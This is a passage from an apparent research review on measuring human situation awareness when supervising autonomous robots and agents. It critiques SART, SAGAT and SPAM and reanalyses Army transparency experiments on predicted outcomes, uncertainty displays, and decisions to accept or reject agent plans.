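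Asking the question can also change the situation awareness it is meant to measure. A soldier who had forgotten about the arrival time will look it up when asked, and will know it from then on. SAGAT has a milder form of this problem, since participants may learn from a question during one freeze what to watch before the next.

### Asking people to rate themselves: SART

Richard Taylor developed SART for the design of aircrew systems. After the task, people rate three things: the demand it placed on their attention, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding of the situation. The experimenter combines the ratings into one score:

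SA = understanding + supply − demand

The full version has ten items. Those on demand cover how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Xu and colleagues used a short version with one item for each part, rated from 1 to 7. A soldier who rates understanding at 6, supply at 5 and demand at 3 gets a score of 8. If the robot's surroundings become busier and the soldier's demand rating rises to 6, the score falls to 5, even if the soldier knows as much about the robot as before.

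This makes SART hard to separate from workload. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone as up to three other vehicles closed in. The study used SART because freezing such short trials would have disrupted them. In all six conditions, people's demand ratings rose with their workload ratings on a separate questionnaire, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

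Higher workload may really reduce situation awareness. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles. SART is a poor way to study this relationship because its formula subtracts demand, which accounts for part of any decline in the score as workload rises.

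A more basic problem is that people cannot report what they don't know they missed. The soldier who never noticed the detour may feel fully informed and give a high rating. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, compared such ratings with tests of knowledge. According to Moens and colleagues' summary of the evidence, a few studies found moderate correlations between SART and either SAGAT or SPAM, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload rather than their SA. Doing well can also raise the ratings, because people may assume afterward that they understood what was going on.

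One study in the review by Moens and colleagues closely fits the explanation that SART mostly reflects confidence. It used QUASA, a test in which people answer factual questions and rate their confidence in each answer. SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. In the resuscitation study by Qu and colleagues, SART scores correlated weakly (0.26) with the researchers' ratings of awareness. Under a stricter rating rule, the correlation dropped to 0.15 and was no longer significant. The researchers took this as a reason to prefer the looser rule, which is a weak argument if SART does mostly reflect confidence.

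SART is still useful because it takes little effort to administer, does not interrupt the task, and works in the field as well as in a simulator. Researchers can also compare SART and SAGAT scores to look for overconfidence, which matters because a supervisor who feels well informed has little reason to check the agent. But SART alone is weak evidence that a display improves SA, because it has no questions about what the robot was doing and its three parts do not correspond to Endsley's three levels.

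### How well SAGAT and SPAM have done

A second meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), compared the two question-based methods, SAGAT and SPAM. It first compared their sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure showed a difference in SA that the researchers expected, for example between two displays. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5 percent across 152 studies, and 94 percent in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with freezes during the task, enough participants, and separate analysis of levels or questions. SPAM's sensitivity was 64 percent.

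Endsley also asked whether people with higher SA scores performed better. The average correlation with performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that these figures are too high because Endsley had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. (Endsley's article had appeared online in 2019, before it was printed.) They included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 papers, for SAGAT, SPAM and other measures together, and the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. SA would then account for about 8 percent of the variance in performance, rather than 21 percent.

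The same critique weakens the sensitivity figures, because Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated how lenient this criterion is for correlations with performance. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in their set. One test then has a 41 percent chance of a significant result. With three tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 percent. A method that researchers usually apply with many questions will therefore look sensitive partly because it gives many chances of a significant result. SAGAT may still be more sensitive than SPAM, but the gap between 85.5 and 64 percent does not reliably measure how much more.

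A correlation of 0.29 also means that a display can raise SA scores without improving performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, likewise found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. A designer who needs supervisors to stop a bad detour therefore has to test whether they stop it, rather than rely on their SA scores.

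### Memory and interruption

Critics have long objected that SAGAT measures memory, because people answer while the screens are dark. If it mainly measured how much people can hold in mind, those with more working memory should score higher. Moens and colleagues report that a meta-analysis found no support for such a link. In the resuscitation study, scores on a working-memory test also had no significant correlation with awareness, although 30 people were too few to rule out a small correlation. These findings make sense if experienced people rely on patterns in long-term memory, as Endsley's theory holds.

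A narrower version of the objection still holds. A soldier may choose not to memorize the exact charge and instead check the gauge when it matters. SAGAT would record this as ignorance, while SPAM would record a quick glance and a correct answer. SPAM is the better test for details that a supervisor can safely look up, but SAGAT is better if nothing will prompt the soldier to check the charge before the robot reaches the hill, because the soldier must then already have it in mind.

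The other common objection is that freezing a task disturbs it. Endsley found harm to performance or workload in none of 11 studies of SAGAT, but in 6 of 15 studies of SPAM. This is surprising because SPAM was meant to avoid interruptions, but its questions compete with the work, whereas a freeze pauses the work while people answer. Bakdash and colleagues point out that Endsley's count treats every non-significant result as no effect, and small studies can easily miss a real effect. Moens and colleagues also found reviews that describe SAGAT as intrusive. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that freezes usually ruin an experiment, but not to show that they do no harm.

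However, nobody can freeze a real battlefield or a busy road. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Endsley co-wrote, gives this as a reason to look for signs of SA in brain activity. So far such measures are indirect. Moens and colleagues note that physiological signals also change with workload and stress, and that eye tracking mainly shows what a person has perceived.

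### When a question tests the display

People can answer a comprehension question by repeating words on the screen, such as "saving power", and they can do the same with a projection question. Suppose one of two displays for the supply robot adds "arrival 14:10, ten minutes late", and the experimenter asks after a freeze when the robot will arrive. People with that display will almost certainly score higher on this Level 3 question, but the result mainly shows that they could read the screen. SPAM would not solve the problem, because people can also reply quickly when the answer is on the screen.

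The display is meant to tell the soldier the arrival time, and a soldier who has read it knows it. This supports a claim about arrival times, but not the broader claim that predicted outcomes help people project what an agent will do. Testing that claim requires questions that neither display answers directly, such as "Would the robot take the gravel track if its battery were full?" or "What will it do if it comes to another steep hill?" A better score on these would mean that people had learned something about the robot from its forecasts.

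In their robot study, Qu and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving all participants the same information. Half saw the robot's position and planned path drawn over the room through a headset, and half saw them on a phone map. At the first freeze, 13 of 15 headset users knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of 15 phone users. Since both displays showed the robot's position, the difference probably came from how they showed it. Transparency experiments can seldom do this, because they test the effect of adding information. Researchers can at least report results separately for the questions that one display answered outright.

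### When an average hides the result

Xu and colleagues published their scores by level, so readers can see differences that an average would have hidden. These are the mean scores for the questions about the mission's progress.

| SA level | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Level 2, comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Level 3, projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
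| Average | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Comprehension dropped by 0.27 and perception rose by 0.15, while the average hardly changed. The average alone would suggest that a pilot can supervise 15 drones with little loss. The exact numbers mean little, because there were only six pilots and they differed widely. The rise in perception may not reflect any improvement in the pilots. In a larger fleet, drones are likely to be working on more of the five buildings, so "all of them" becomes a better guess.

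Averaging the scores would also have shrunk the headset's advantage in the robot study, because headset users were better only at perceiving the robot. They did no better at comprehension or projection, or at any level of awareness of their surroundings. The Army's researchers, likewise, could report gains in Level 2 and Level 3 SA only because they scored the levels separately.

SART's single score can mislead in a similar way. In a third of the trials, Wang and colleagues gave participants no picture, only a vest that vibrated to signal the direction of each approaching vehicle. Overall SART scores were significantly higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone, but ratings of understanding were not. A reader who saw only the total might conclude that people understood the situation better through the vest. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the approaching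 vehicles after each trial. Comparing those reports with the simulation would have tested their understanding directly, but the study used only the SART and workload ratings as outcome measures.

Separate analysis also raises the risk of a chance finding, because each extra comparison could produce one. The headset's advantage came from one of three questions about perceiving the robot, and the other two showed no significant difference. The researchers thought one of those two was too easy, and participants could probably hear the robot during the other. Experimenters can limit the risk by deciding before the study which levels a display should affect.

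### When nobody asks about uncertainty

In *FleetScape*, GPS errors shifted each drone's displayed position by up to three meters, and the display marked the size of the possible error around each drone model. None of the six questions asked how far off a position might be. The closest were those about stopped drones, because the system declared a drone's GPS lost when the possible error passed one meter. This omission did not harm the study, which compared fleet sizes rather than displays. But in a comparison of the display with and without the error markings, pilots could learn a great deal from the markings without scoring higher on these questions.

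"No further gain" from uncertainty information can therefore mean that the information did not help, or that no question tested whether it did. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to ask questions that only someone who understood the uncertainty could answer well. For a drone, the question might be whether it could be within two meters of a wall, and for the supply robot, the latest time the supplies are likely to arrive. If the display gives a delay of five to twenty minutes, a soldier who remembers only "about ten minutes late" will get this wrong. The experimenter can score the answer against the range of arrival times in repeated runs of the simulation.

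Even good questions about uncertainty may not capture the main benefit of displaying it. For example, two soldiers can both know that the robot is forecast to arrive ten minutes late. If only one of them knows how unreliable that forecast is, this may affect only their decisions about whether to wait for the supplies.

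## The Autonomous Squad Member experiments, 2015 to 2020

The Army's own experiments had both of these problems with questions. In the first experiment, some participants had to answer questions about things their display did not show. For the second, the published descriptions mention no question that required an understanding of uncertainty. The project produced at least five papers but probably only three experiments. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) calls the last experiment the project's "third and final study", so the 2016 and 2017 papers probably report a single experiment, separate from the one in 2015.

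### A pilot with three groups

Boyce and colleagues tested 45 college students in three groups of 15, each with a different display. The robot was a small vehicle icon that moved along a fixed path on a map.

- Group 1 saw four icons for the robot's resources (perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication), which turned from green to yellow to red as a resource ran down.
- Group 2 also saw colored zones on the map. Red zones marked possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult terrain, and green zones marked friendly fire support, clear communication or smooth terrain.
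- Group 3 also saw a second set of four icons, for the resources the robot expected to have left at the end of the route. The opacity of each zone showed whether the robot was certain about it.

Group 3 therefore got both predictions and uncertainty information, so the experiment could not have separated the effects of the two even if this group had done much better than the others.

The students watched six missions and answered eight questions three times in each. These are the average shares of correct answers.

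| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 0.924 | 0.859 | 0.867 |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 0.793 | 0.869 | 0.763 |
| Which resource does the robot need to be least concerned about? | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.768 |
| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.682 |
| When did the current status last change? | 0.595 | 0.627 | 0.643 |
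| How many hazard zones are visible? | 0.608 | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 0.371 | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 0.308 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

In the last row, group 2 scored much higher than group 1 on comprehension (Level 2 SA). However, the resources fell because the robot had crossed a hazard zone, and group 1's display didn't show hazard zones, so the right answer for group 1 was "I don't know". Group 1's scores on this question varied widely between people (the standard deviation was 0.317), as they would if some students gave that answer and others guessed. Boyce and colleagues decided the comparison was unfair to group 1 and left the three hazard questions out of their analysis of all three groups.

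That analysis used four of the remaining questions and did show a significant effect of the display (p = 0.014). The researchers took this as partial support for their hypothesis that awareness rises with each level of transparency. But the averages don't fit that hypothesis. They were 0.782 for group 1, 0.784 for group 2, and 0.760 for group 3, which had the most information. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups on any individual question.

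Groups 2 and 3 both had zones on their displays, so comparing them is fairer. The researchers tested six of the eight questions together and found that the groups differed even less than chance alone would usually produce (F(6,23) = 0.185, p = 0.978). However, the test left out the two questions on which group 3 fell furthest behind group 2. "Why were the resources reduced?" overlapped too much with the question about the type of hazard, and scores on "Which resources were last reduced?" were much more spread out in one group than in the other.

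The published means and standard deviations allow a rough check of both. On "why", group 3 scored 0.063 lower, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in such a difference) of about 0.054, so chance could easily explain the gap. On "last reduced", group 3 scored 0.106 lower, with a standard error of about 0.034. That gap of about three standard errors (p ≈ 0.005) would just remain significant after a correction for picking one question out of eight. However, the scores were far from normally distributed, so this result is only suggestive.

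If the second gap is real, it may be because group 3 mixed up two similar sets of resource icons, one showing current status and the other predicted status. Boyce and colleagues suggested that future displays make the predictions look less like the current status. When asked afterward which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 people in group 3 named the current status icons. None named the predicted status icons or the uncertainty markings.

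Participants also had little reason to use the predictions, because none of the eight questions was about the future, and one was not about the robot. The experiment did not measure projection (Level 3 SA), the level that predicted outcomes should help most. The null result is therefore very weak evidence about whether forecasts help people foresee what a robot will do.

Workload ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Trust in automation, measured by questionnaire before and after the task, rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in group 2 and fell slightly in the other two groups. The change in trust differed between groups overall (p = 0.045), but no pair of groups differed significantly. Boyce and colleagues thought people might trust a display most when it contains only what they feel they need. They described the study as better suited as a pilot.

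Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2015), in *The effects of agent transparency on human interaction with an autonomous robotic agent*, likewise compared three levels of information and found that more information did not improve awareness. This conference paper, which Boyce also co-authored, probably describes the same experiment, so it should not count as a second null result.

### The redesigned display

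The next experiment fixed several of these weaknesses. Each participant used all four displays, in an order that varied from person to person. This makes differences between displays easier to detect, because a participant's good memory helps with every display. The researchers also added predictions and uncertainty in separate steps and asked participants about the future.

They replaced the second set of resource icons with a small at-a-glance panel, which had icons for the robot's plan, its motive and the predicted outcome. Red blocks beside the outcome icon showed how large a loss the action would cause, with one block for low, two for moderate and three for severe. In the supply robot's detour, a clock with two red blocks would mean a moderate loss of time.

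| Display | What it added | The supply robot's detour |
|---|---|---|
| SAT 1 | Location, goal, plan and resource levels; what the robot perceived around it and took the squad to be doing | Low battery; heading for the rally point by the gravel track |
| SAT 1+2 | An icon for the main motive behind the action | Resources |
| SAT 1+2+3 | An icon for the predicted outcome, with one to three red blocks | A clock with two blocks |
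| SAT 1+2+3+U | Signs of the robot's uncertainty | A clock with two solid blocks and one semi-opaque block; a faint area around a hazard |

Published accounts of the uncertainty signs differ. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the researchers' 2018 summary, mentions only auras around the icons for things the robot had perceived. Bhaskara's description of the 2016 paper also mentions semi-opaque blocks beside the predicted outcome. One solid and one semi-opaque block meant that the action would certainly have a low cost and might have a moderate one. If this description is right, the display also showed uncertainty about the predicted outcome, which makes the experiment more directly relevant to uncertain predictions than the 2018 summary suggests.

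Participants monitored the robot's display while watching a virtual environment for threats. After the robot acted in response to an obstacle, the simulation paused for SAGAT-style questions about the robot's status (Level 1), its reasoning (Level 2) and the projected outcomes of its action (Level 3). Selkowitz and colleagues report 60 participants in the 2017 paper. They also measured trust, workload, usability, participants' confidence in their own awareness, and "cognitive processing", for which they tracked eye movements.

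The 2016 and 2017 papers most likely share all or most of their sample. Bhaskara's account of the 2016 paper and the 2018 summary's account of the 2017 paper agree on which displays differed significantly, for all three levels of awareness and for trust. Two separate groups of people would probably not have produced exactly the same set of significant differences. The laboratory's count of three studies also suggests a shared sample, so the 2017 paper is best read as a fuller report of the 2016 study rather than a replication.

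### What the second experiment found

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Level 1 SA | No significant differences |
| Level 2 SA | Higher with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1+2 |
| Level 3 SA | Higher with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1 or SAT 1+2 |
| Trust | Higher with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1 or SAT 1+2 |
| Workload and usability ratings | No significant differences |
| Eye movements | Longer fixations with more information |

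No other difference between displays in awareness or trust was significant. In particular, SAT 1+2+3+U did not differ significantly from any other display.

The 2018 summary gives two effect sizes for awareness, 0.061 and 0.066, but no average scores, so readers cannot tell from it how many more questions people answered correctly. Both effect sizes appear in its sentence about comprehension, but one presumably belongs to projection. They are values of eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that is associated with the choice of display. By convention, about 6 percent is a medium-sized effect.

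The gain in projection is the easier result to understand. People answered questions about the projected outcomes of the robot's action, which two of the four displays showed. They did better with one of those two displays than with either display that left the outcomes out. This shows that people noticed the red blocks, understood them and remembered them through a freeze while also looking for threats. Group 3 in the pilot may not have done so with its second set of icons. The result is not evidence that people could predict the robot's behavior in a situation the display had not covered.

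Comprehension scores were significantly higher with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1+2, but no other difference between the displays was significant. Adding the motive icon to SAT 1 did not significantly improve comprehension, and neither did adding both the motive icon and the predicted outcome. This unexpected pattern could occur if SAT 1+2 had the lowest average, perhaps because the motive icon confused people until they could see a predicted outcome beside it, or perhaps by chance.

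The SAT 1 baseline may also have been more informative than its label suggests. According to the 2018 summary, it already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning. If people could infer the robot's motive from that, SAT 2 added little. The evidence that predicted outcomes improve comprehension comes from only one comparison, compared with two for projection.

Trust followed the same pattern as projection, with a somewhat larger effect (0.097), and fell slightly but not significantly when the display added uncertainty. Whether higher trust is desirable depends on how often the robot is right. The laboratory notes that most research up to 2019 had used agents that never made mistakes. With such an agent, more trust is always better, and researchers cannot distinguish justified trust from a general liking for informative displays.

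The eye-tracking results complicate the finding on workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that people's gaze rested longer on the displays as transparency increased, which they count as higher mental workload. Selkowitz and colleagues called it greater cognitive processing and found no difference in how hard people felt they were working. Longer fixations could mean that people were thinking harder about the robot, or only that they had more symbols to decode. For a soldier, the reason matters less than the time spent looking at the display, because that time is taken from watching the surroundings.

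### Did predictions help more than uncertainty?

Bhaskara summarizes the results as showing that predicted outcomes improved comprehension and projection more when the display did not also include uncertainty. The significance tests do not establish this, because they do not show that the display with predicted outcomes (SAT 1+2+3) differed significantly from the one that added uncertainty (SAT 1+2+3+U). They show only that the first did significantly better than other displays and that the second did not do significantly better than any.

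An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose people answer 60 percent of the Level 2 questions correctly with SAT 1+2, 70 percent with SAT 1+2+3, and 66 percent with SAT 1+2+3+U, and that each difference between two displays has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 60 participants, a difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least twice its standard error, here 8 percentage points, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

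| Comparison (invented figures) | Difference | Difference ÷ standard error | Significant? | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT 1+2+3 minus SAT 1+2 | 0.10 | 2.5 | Yes | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| SAT 1+2+3+U minus SAT 1+2 | 0.06 | 1.5 | No | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| SAT 1+2+3 minus SAT 1+2+3+U | 0.04 | 1.0 | No | −0.04 to 0.12 |

These figures reproduce the published pattern for the three displays. The last row is the only direct comparison of predictions with and without uncertainty, and it is inconclusive. Adding uncertainty could have had any effect from lowering scores by 12 percentage points to raising them by 4. The real experiment had its own averages and standard errors, but its direct comparison was not significant either, so its data do not show whether uncertainty information lowered awareness.

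"More than" could also refer to the size of two steps. On this reading, the claim is that adding predictions changed scores more than adding uncertainty did:

effect of predictions = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10

effect of uncertainty = 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04

difference between the effects = 0.10 − (−0.04) = 0.14

The gap of 0.14 is less precise than the other differences because the score for SAT 1+2+3 enters it twice. If scores vary and correlate equally across the displays, its standard error is 0.04 × √3, or about 0.07. The gap is then about twice its standard error, which is at the threshold for significance. These invented data therefore give borderline support to the claim that predictions were the more useful addition, and no support to the claim that the display without uncertainty was better.

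Luck could have distorted this second comparison. If people happened to do a little too well with SAT 1+2+3, that would exaggerate the gain from adding predictions and make the next step look like a loss. SAT 1+2+3 had the highest score of the four displays, so its score is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck, and both effects would probably shrink somewhat if someone repeated the experiment.

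The 2018 summary compares displays only in pairs, so it does not include this test. Anyone with the original scores could run it by calculating each participant's gain from predictions minus their gain from uncertainty, then testing whether the average differs from zero.

Showing that uncertainty makes no real difference would take more participants. In the invented example, suppose a designer would ignore any change smaller than 5 percentage points. The confidence interval would then have to fit between −0.05 and 0.05, but it extends 0.08 on each side of the estimate. Narrowing it would take at least 154 participants instead of 60, and 154 would be enough only if the estimated effect were exactly zero.

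### Why uncertainty might not have helped

Low statistical power is the first possibility to consider because it may leave nothing else to explain. If adding uncertainty really changed scores by 4 points in either direction, an experiment as precise as the invented one would have only about a 17 percent chance of a significant result. We can't tell from power alone whether the experiment missed a benefit, a harm or neither.

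Clutter is a more specific explanation. Semi-opaque blocks and faint borders give people more to read in a small panel, and the longer fixations suggest that people spent effort on the additional symbols. The pilot's group 3 also fits, since its participants neglected the prediction icons and had poor memory for which resources had last fallen. But general clutter should make basic facts harder to pick out, and Level 1 scores in the second experiment did not differ significantly between displays. Workload and usability ratings did not get significantly worse either, and scores went up when predictions were added, even though they also added symbols.

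These objections don't rule out a narrower version of the clutter argument, in which the blocks may have been easy to see but also easy to misread. Suppose the display shows one solid and one semi-opaque block, and the soldier later has to report the predicted cost. The robot's main forecast is a low cost, but a soldier who remembers "two blocks" will answer "moderate". Someone using SAT 1+2+3 would have seen one block and answered correctly. A different symbol for uncertainty would fix this kind of error, whereas the fix for general clutter would be to leave uncertainty out.

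Another explanation is that people could apparently answer all the questions, which covered status, reasoning and projected outcomes, without knowing the robot's level of uncertainty. The researchers similarly concluded in the 2018 summary that the additional nuance was not necessary for awareness in the task they had set.

People also had no decision to make in the task, so they lost nothing by remembering a forecast and ignoring its uncertainty. This explanation is more plausible because uncertainty information has helped in studies where people had to accept or reject an agent's plan.

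The last two explanations have the most support, because they follow from known features of the experiment and do not assume that uncertainty information harmed anyone. They also fit together, since people have little reason to learn something that affects neither their answers nor their actions. To distinguish them from the clutter explanation, an experimenter could keep the four displays and add a question such as "What is the highest cost this action could have?" If the original questions were the problem, people with SAT 1+2+3+U should do better on the new question and about as well as before on the old ones. If clutter was the problem, they should do worse on the old questions and gain little on the new one.

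### Two opposite readings

Bhaskara drew a different lesson from this experiment than van de Merwe and colleagues did. Bhaskara took the result as support for the view that "providing too much information to operators is not necessarily a good thing", and suggested that the additional information might have overwhelmed people. But the significant differences Bhaskara lists do not include a drop in awareness when uncertainty information was added, so operators may have failed to benefit from the information without being overwhelmed by it.

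van de Merwe and colleagues instead credited uncertainty with part of the improvement. In their words, "adding affordances, hazards, environmental constraints, and uncertainties" seemed to give operators a better picture of the situation. But the display with uncertainty was not significantly better than any of the others, even the one with only basic status. The significant gains all belonged to SAT 1+2+3, which had no uncertainty information.

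The two reviews may differ partly because they used different papers. Bhaskara relied on the 2016 paper, where Selkowitz and colleagues wrote in the abstract that people maintained awareness best when the robot provided outcome predictions along with its plans and reasons. A reader of that abstract would expect awareness to peak at SAT 1+2+3. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues lists the 2017 paper, whose abstract reports that people had greater awareness with higher-level displays than with lower-level ones, so a reader would expect awareness to rise steadily up to SAT 1+2+3+U.

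The later review's method also favors the simpler message. To compare 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues treated transparency as a scale from less to more and recorded whether each outcome went up, went down or stayed the same. An experiment in which scores rise at the third step and then level off or dip is recorded as an increase. This is a reasonable way to survey a varied literature, but it hides the step at which scores improved, which a designer needs to know when deciding whether to display uncertainty.

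The 2018 summary's statement that uncertainty "did not further benefit" performance is the closest to the data. It is still slightly too strong if it means there was no benefit, because the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

### When the robot makes mistakes

In the third experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) examined the effects of occasional robot errors instead of uncertainty. Participants watched simulated squads of soldiers, each with a robot, cross a training course, and evaluated the robots. The soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but in some squads the robot occasionally misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing.

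The display always showed the robot's action, the reason for it and the expected outcome. In some trials it also showed the logic behind the reason. For the supply robot, the basic display might show that the robot took the gravel track to save power and would take longer as a result. The more detailed display might add that the robot had compared its remaining charge with the slope and found the charge too low. Because every trial included predicted outcomes, the experiment could test the effect of more detailed explanations but not the effect of predictions.

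The deeper explanation made little difference. van de Merwe and colleagues record no improvement in awareness. Only one monitoring study in their review, evidently this one, measured awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them. According to the Army Research Laboratory, the additional information raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information. In the second experiment, too, adding the robot's reasoning to its status on the display did not significantly improve comprehension. Across the project, the case for showing a robot's reasons to someone who only monitors it is weaker than the case for showing predicted outcomes.

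The robot's errors had a much larger effect. People who had seen one trusted the robot less and rated it less likable, intelligent, safe and reliable. Their reliability ratings recovered only slowly while the robot made no further errors, and their confidence in those ratings stayed lower for the rest of the trials.

These reactions are at least partly reasonable, though they may look like a failure of transparency. Suppose the supply robot makes one mistake in its first ten encounters. Someone who keeps count will put its reliability at 90 percent. After ten more encounters without an error, the figure will be 95 percent, and it will never return to 100. A slow recovery is therefore not by itself a sign of excessive distrust. To show that people rated the robot too harshly, researchers would have to compare those ratings with its actual error rate.

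The experiment also made the errors unusually easy to recognize. The soldiers always responded correctly, so a participant could presumably spot a mistake without reading the explanation, by noticing that the robot was acting differently from them. A supervisor alone with an agent can't make that comparison. If the robot heads for the steep hill with a quarter of its charge left, the only warning may be a forecast on the display, and the supervisor has to decide whether to believe it and whether to stop the robot.

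## Predictions, uncertainty and the decision to accept or reject an agent's plan

Suppose the supply robot needs the soldier's approval to leave the direct path, and it proposes the gravel track. The soldier could refuse a good detour or accept a bad one, so researchers score the two kinds of mistake separately. Correct acceptance is the share of an agent's good plans that people follow, and correct rejection is the share of its bad plans that they refuse. A display that only makes people more trusting will raise correct acceptance and lower correct rejection, so it would look like an improvement if researchers measured only correct acceptance.

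Most experiments on such decisions did not measure situation awareness (SA), but they provide indirect evidence about it, because people cannot accept good plans and reject bad ones without knowing something that distinguishes them. However, we cannot tell from a good decision what the person knew. A soldier who rejects the gravel track may have foreseen that the supplies would be late (Level 3 SA), or may only have noticed a warning symbol (Level 1 SA).

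### Uncertainty and the refusal of bad plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from an agent. According to Bhaskara, participants first watched the vehicles' positions and read four messages, two of which mattered for the task. They then received a mission, and the agent recommended Plan A, with Plan B as the alternative. Participants weighed the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against the commander's wishes and chose a plan.

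| Display | What it showed | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The plan, for example which boat would search which sector | 76% | 55% |
| Reasoning | Also the factors behind the recommendation, in text and in a wheel-shaped chart | 87% | 67% |
| Reasoning and uncertainty | Also see-through chart wedges and vehicle icons, and a sentence such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" | 89% | 81% |

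(The first row is derived from the gains over the basic display that Bhaskara reports.) Showing the agent's reasoning improved both correct acceptance and correct rejection. Adding uncertainty then significantly improved correct rejection, by 14 percentage points, but the 2-point change in correct acceptance was not significant. Decision times and workload ratings did not differ between the displays.

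Accounts of the third display differ. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, describe the highest level in experiments of this kind as "projected outcomes/uncertainty", which suggests that participants also saw predictions. Bhaskara's more detailed description mentions only signs of uncertainty. The sentence about fog concerns the future but gives no forecast of the vehicle's speed. The gain in correct rejection is therefore best read as an effect of uncertainty information, and the experiment provides little evidence about predicted outcomes.

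The uncertainty signs might have just made the agent look unreliable, so that people refused more plans of every kind. In that case they would also have refused more good plans, and they did not. Signal detection theory, a set of methods for analyzing yes-or-no judgments, separates these possibilities with two statistics:

discrimination: d′ = z(correct acceptance) + z(correct rejection)

bias: c = [z(correct rejection) − z(correct acceptance)] / 2

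Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling good plans from bad ones, and a negative c means they lean toward accepting. Rough calculations from the averages give d′ values of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1 across the three displays. Adding uncertainty moves c from about −0.34 to −0.17, so people leaned less toward accepting while also getting better at telling the plans apart.

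One explanation is that the uncertainty signs showed supervisors what was worth checking. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" directs a supervisor to check the fog, the vehicle's sensitivity to it, and any message that mentions the weather. In the squad robot experiment, where uncertainty information did not further improve awareness, participants were not given a plan to accept or reject, so they had no reason to check anything. Mercado and colleagues also made sure that the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so people who followed up a sign of uncertainty could rely on what they found.

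People trusted the agent's choice of plans more with the third display than with the basic one, although they rejected more of its bad plans. The SAT model's designers hoped for this kind of trust. The experiment did not show whether people understood the agent better, because it recorded their choices and ratings but not their situation awareness.

### When uncertainty information is worth most

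The agent's bad plans are where the uncertainty information helped, so it is worth more when there are more of them. If the agent is right with probability r, the share of all decisions that people get right is:

overall accuracy = r × correct acceptance + (1 − r) × correct rejection

For an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, the reasoning display gives 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.67, or 85.0 percent.

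| Agent is right | Reasoning only | Reasoning and uncertainty | Gain | Accepting every plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 85.0% | 88.2% | 3.2 points | 90% |
| 60% of the time | 79.0% | 85.8% | 6.8 points | 60% |

The gain more than doubles when the agent errs four times as often. It does not quadruple, because part of it comes from the 2-point rise in correct acceptance, which may be due to chance.

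The last column shows that, with the more reliable agent, a person who accepted every plan without looking would be right more often than the supervisors were, even when the supervisors had uncertainty information. Compared with accepting every plan, a supervisor gains correct decisions by rejecting bad plans and loses some by rejecting good ones. With the reasoning display, the gains outweigh the losses only if the agent is right less than about 84 percent of the time. Uncertainty information raises that limit to about 88 percent.

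Wrongly accepting a plan and wrongly refusing one are seldom equally harmful, although this comparison weights them equally. Refusing a good detour may delay the squad by ten minutes, while accepting a bad one may mean losing the robot. With an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, the supervisor is worth having if a wrong acceptance does at least 1.75 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That threshold falls to 1.22 times when the supervisor has uncertainty information.

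The calculation also assumes that people would accept and refuse plans at the same rates however reliable the agent is. Those rates may differ if complacency leads people to check a reliable agent less.

### Predictions and uncertainty in separate steps

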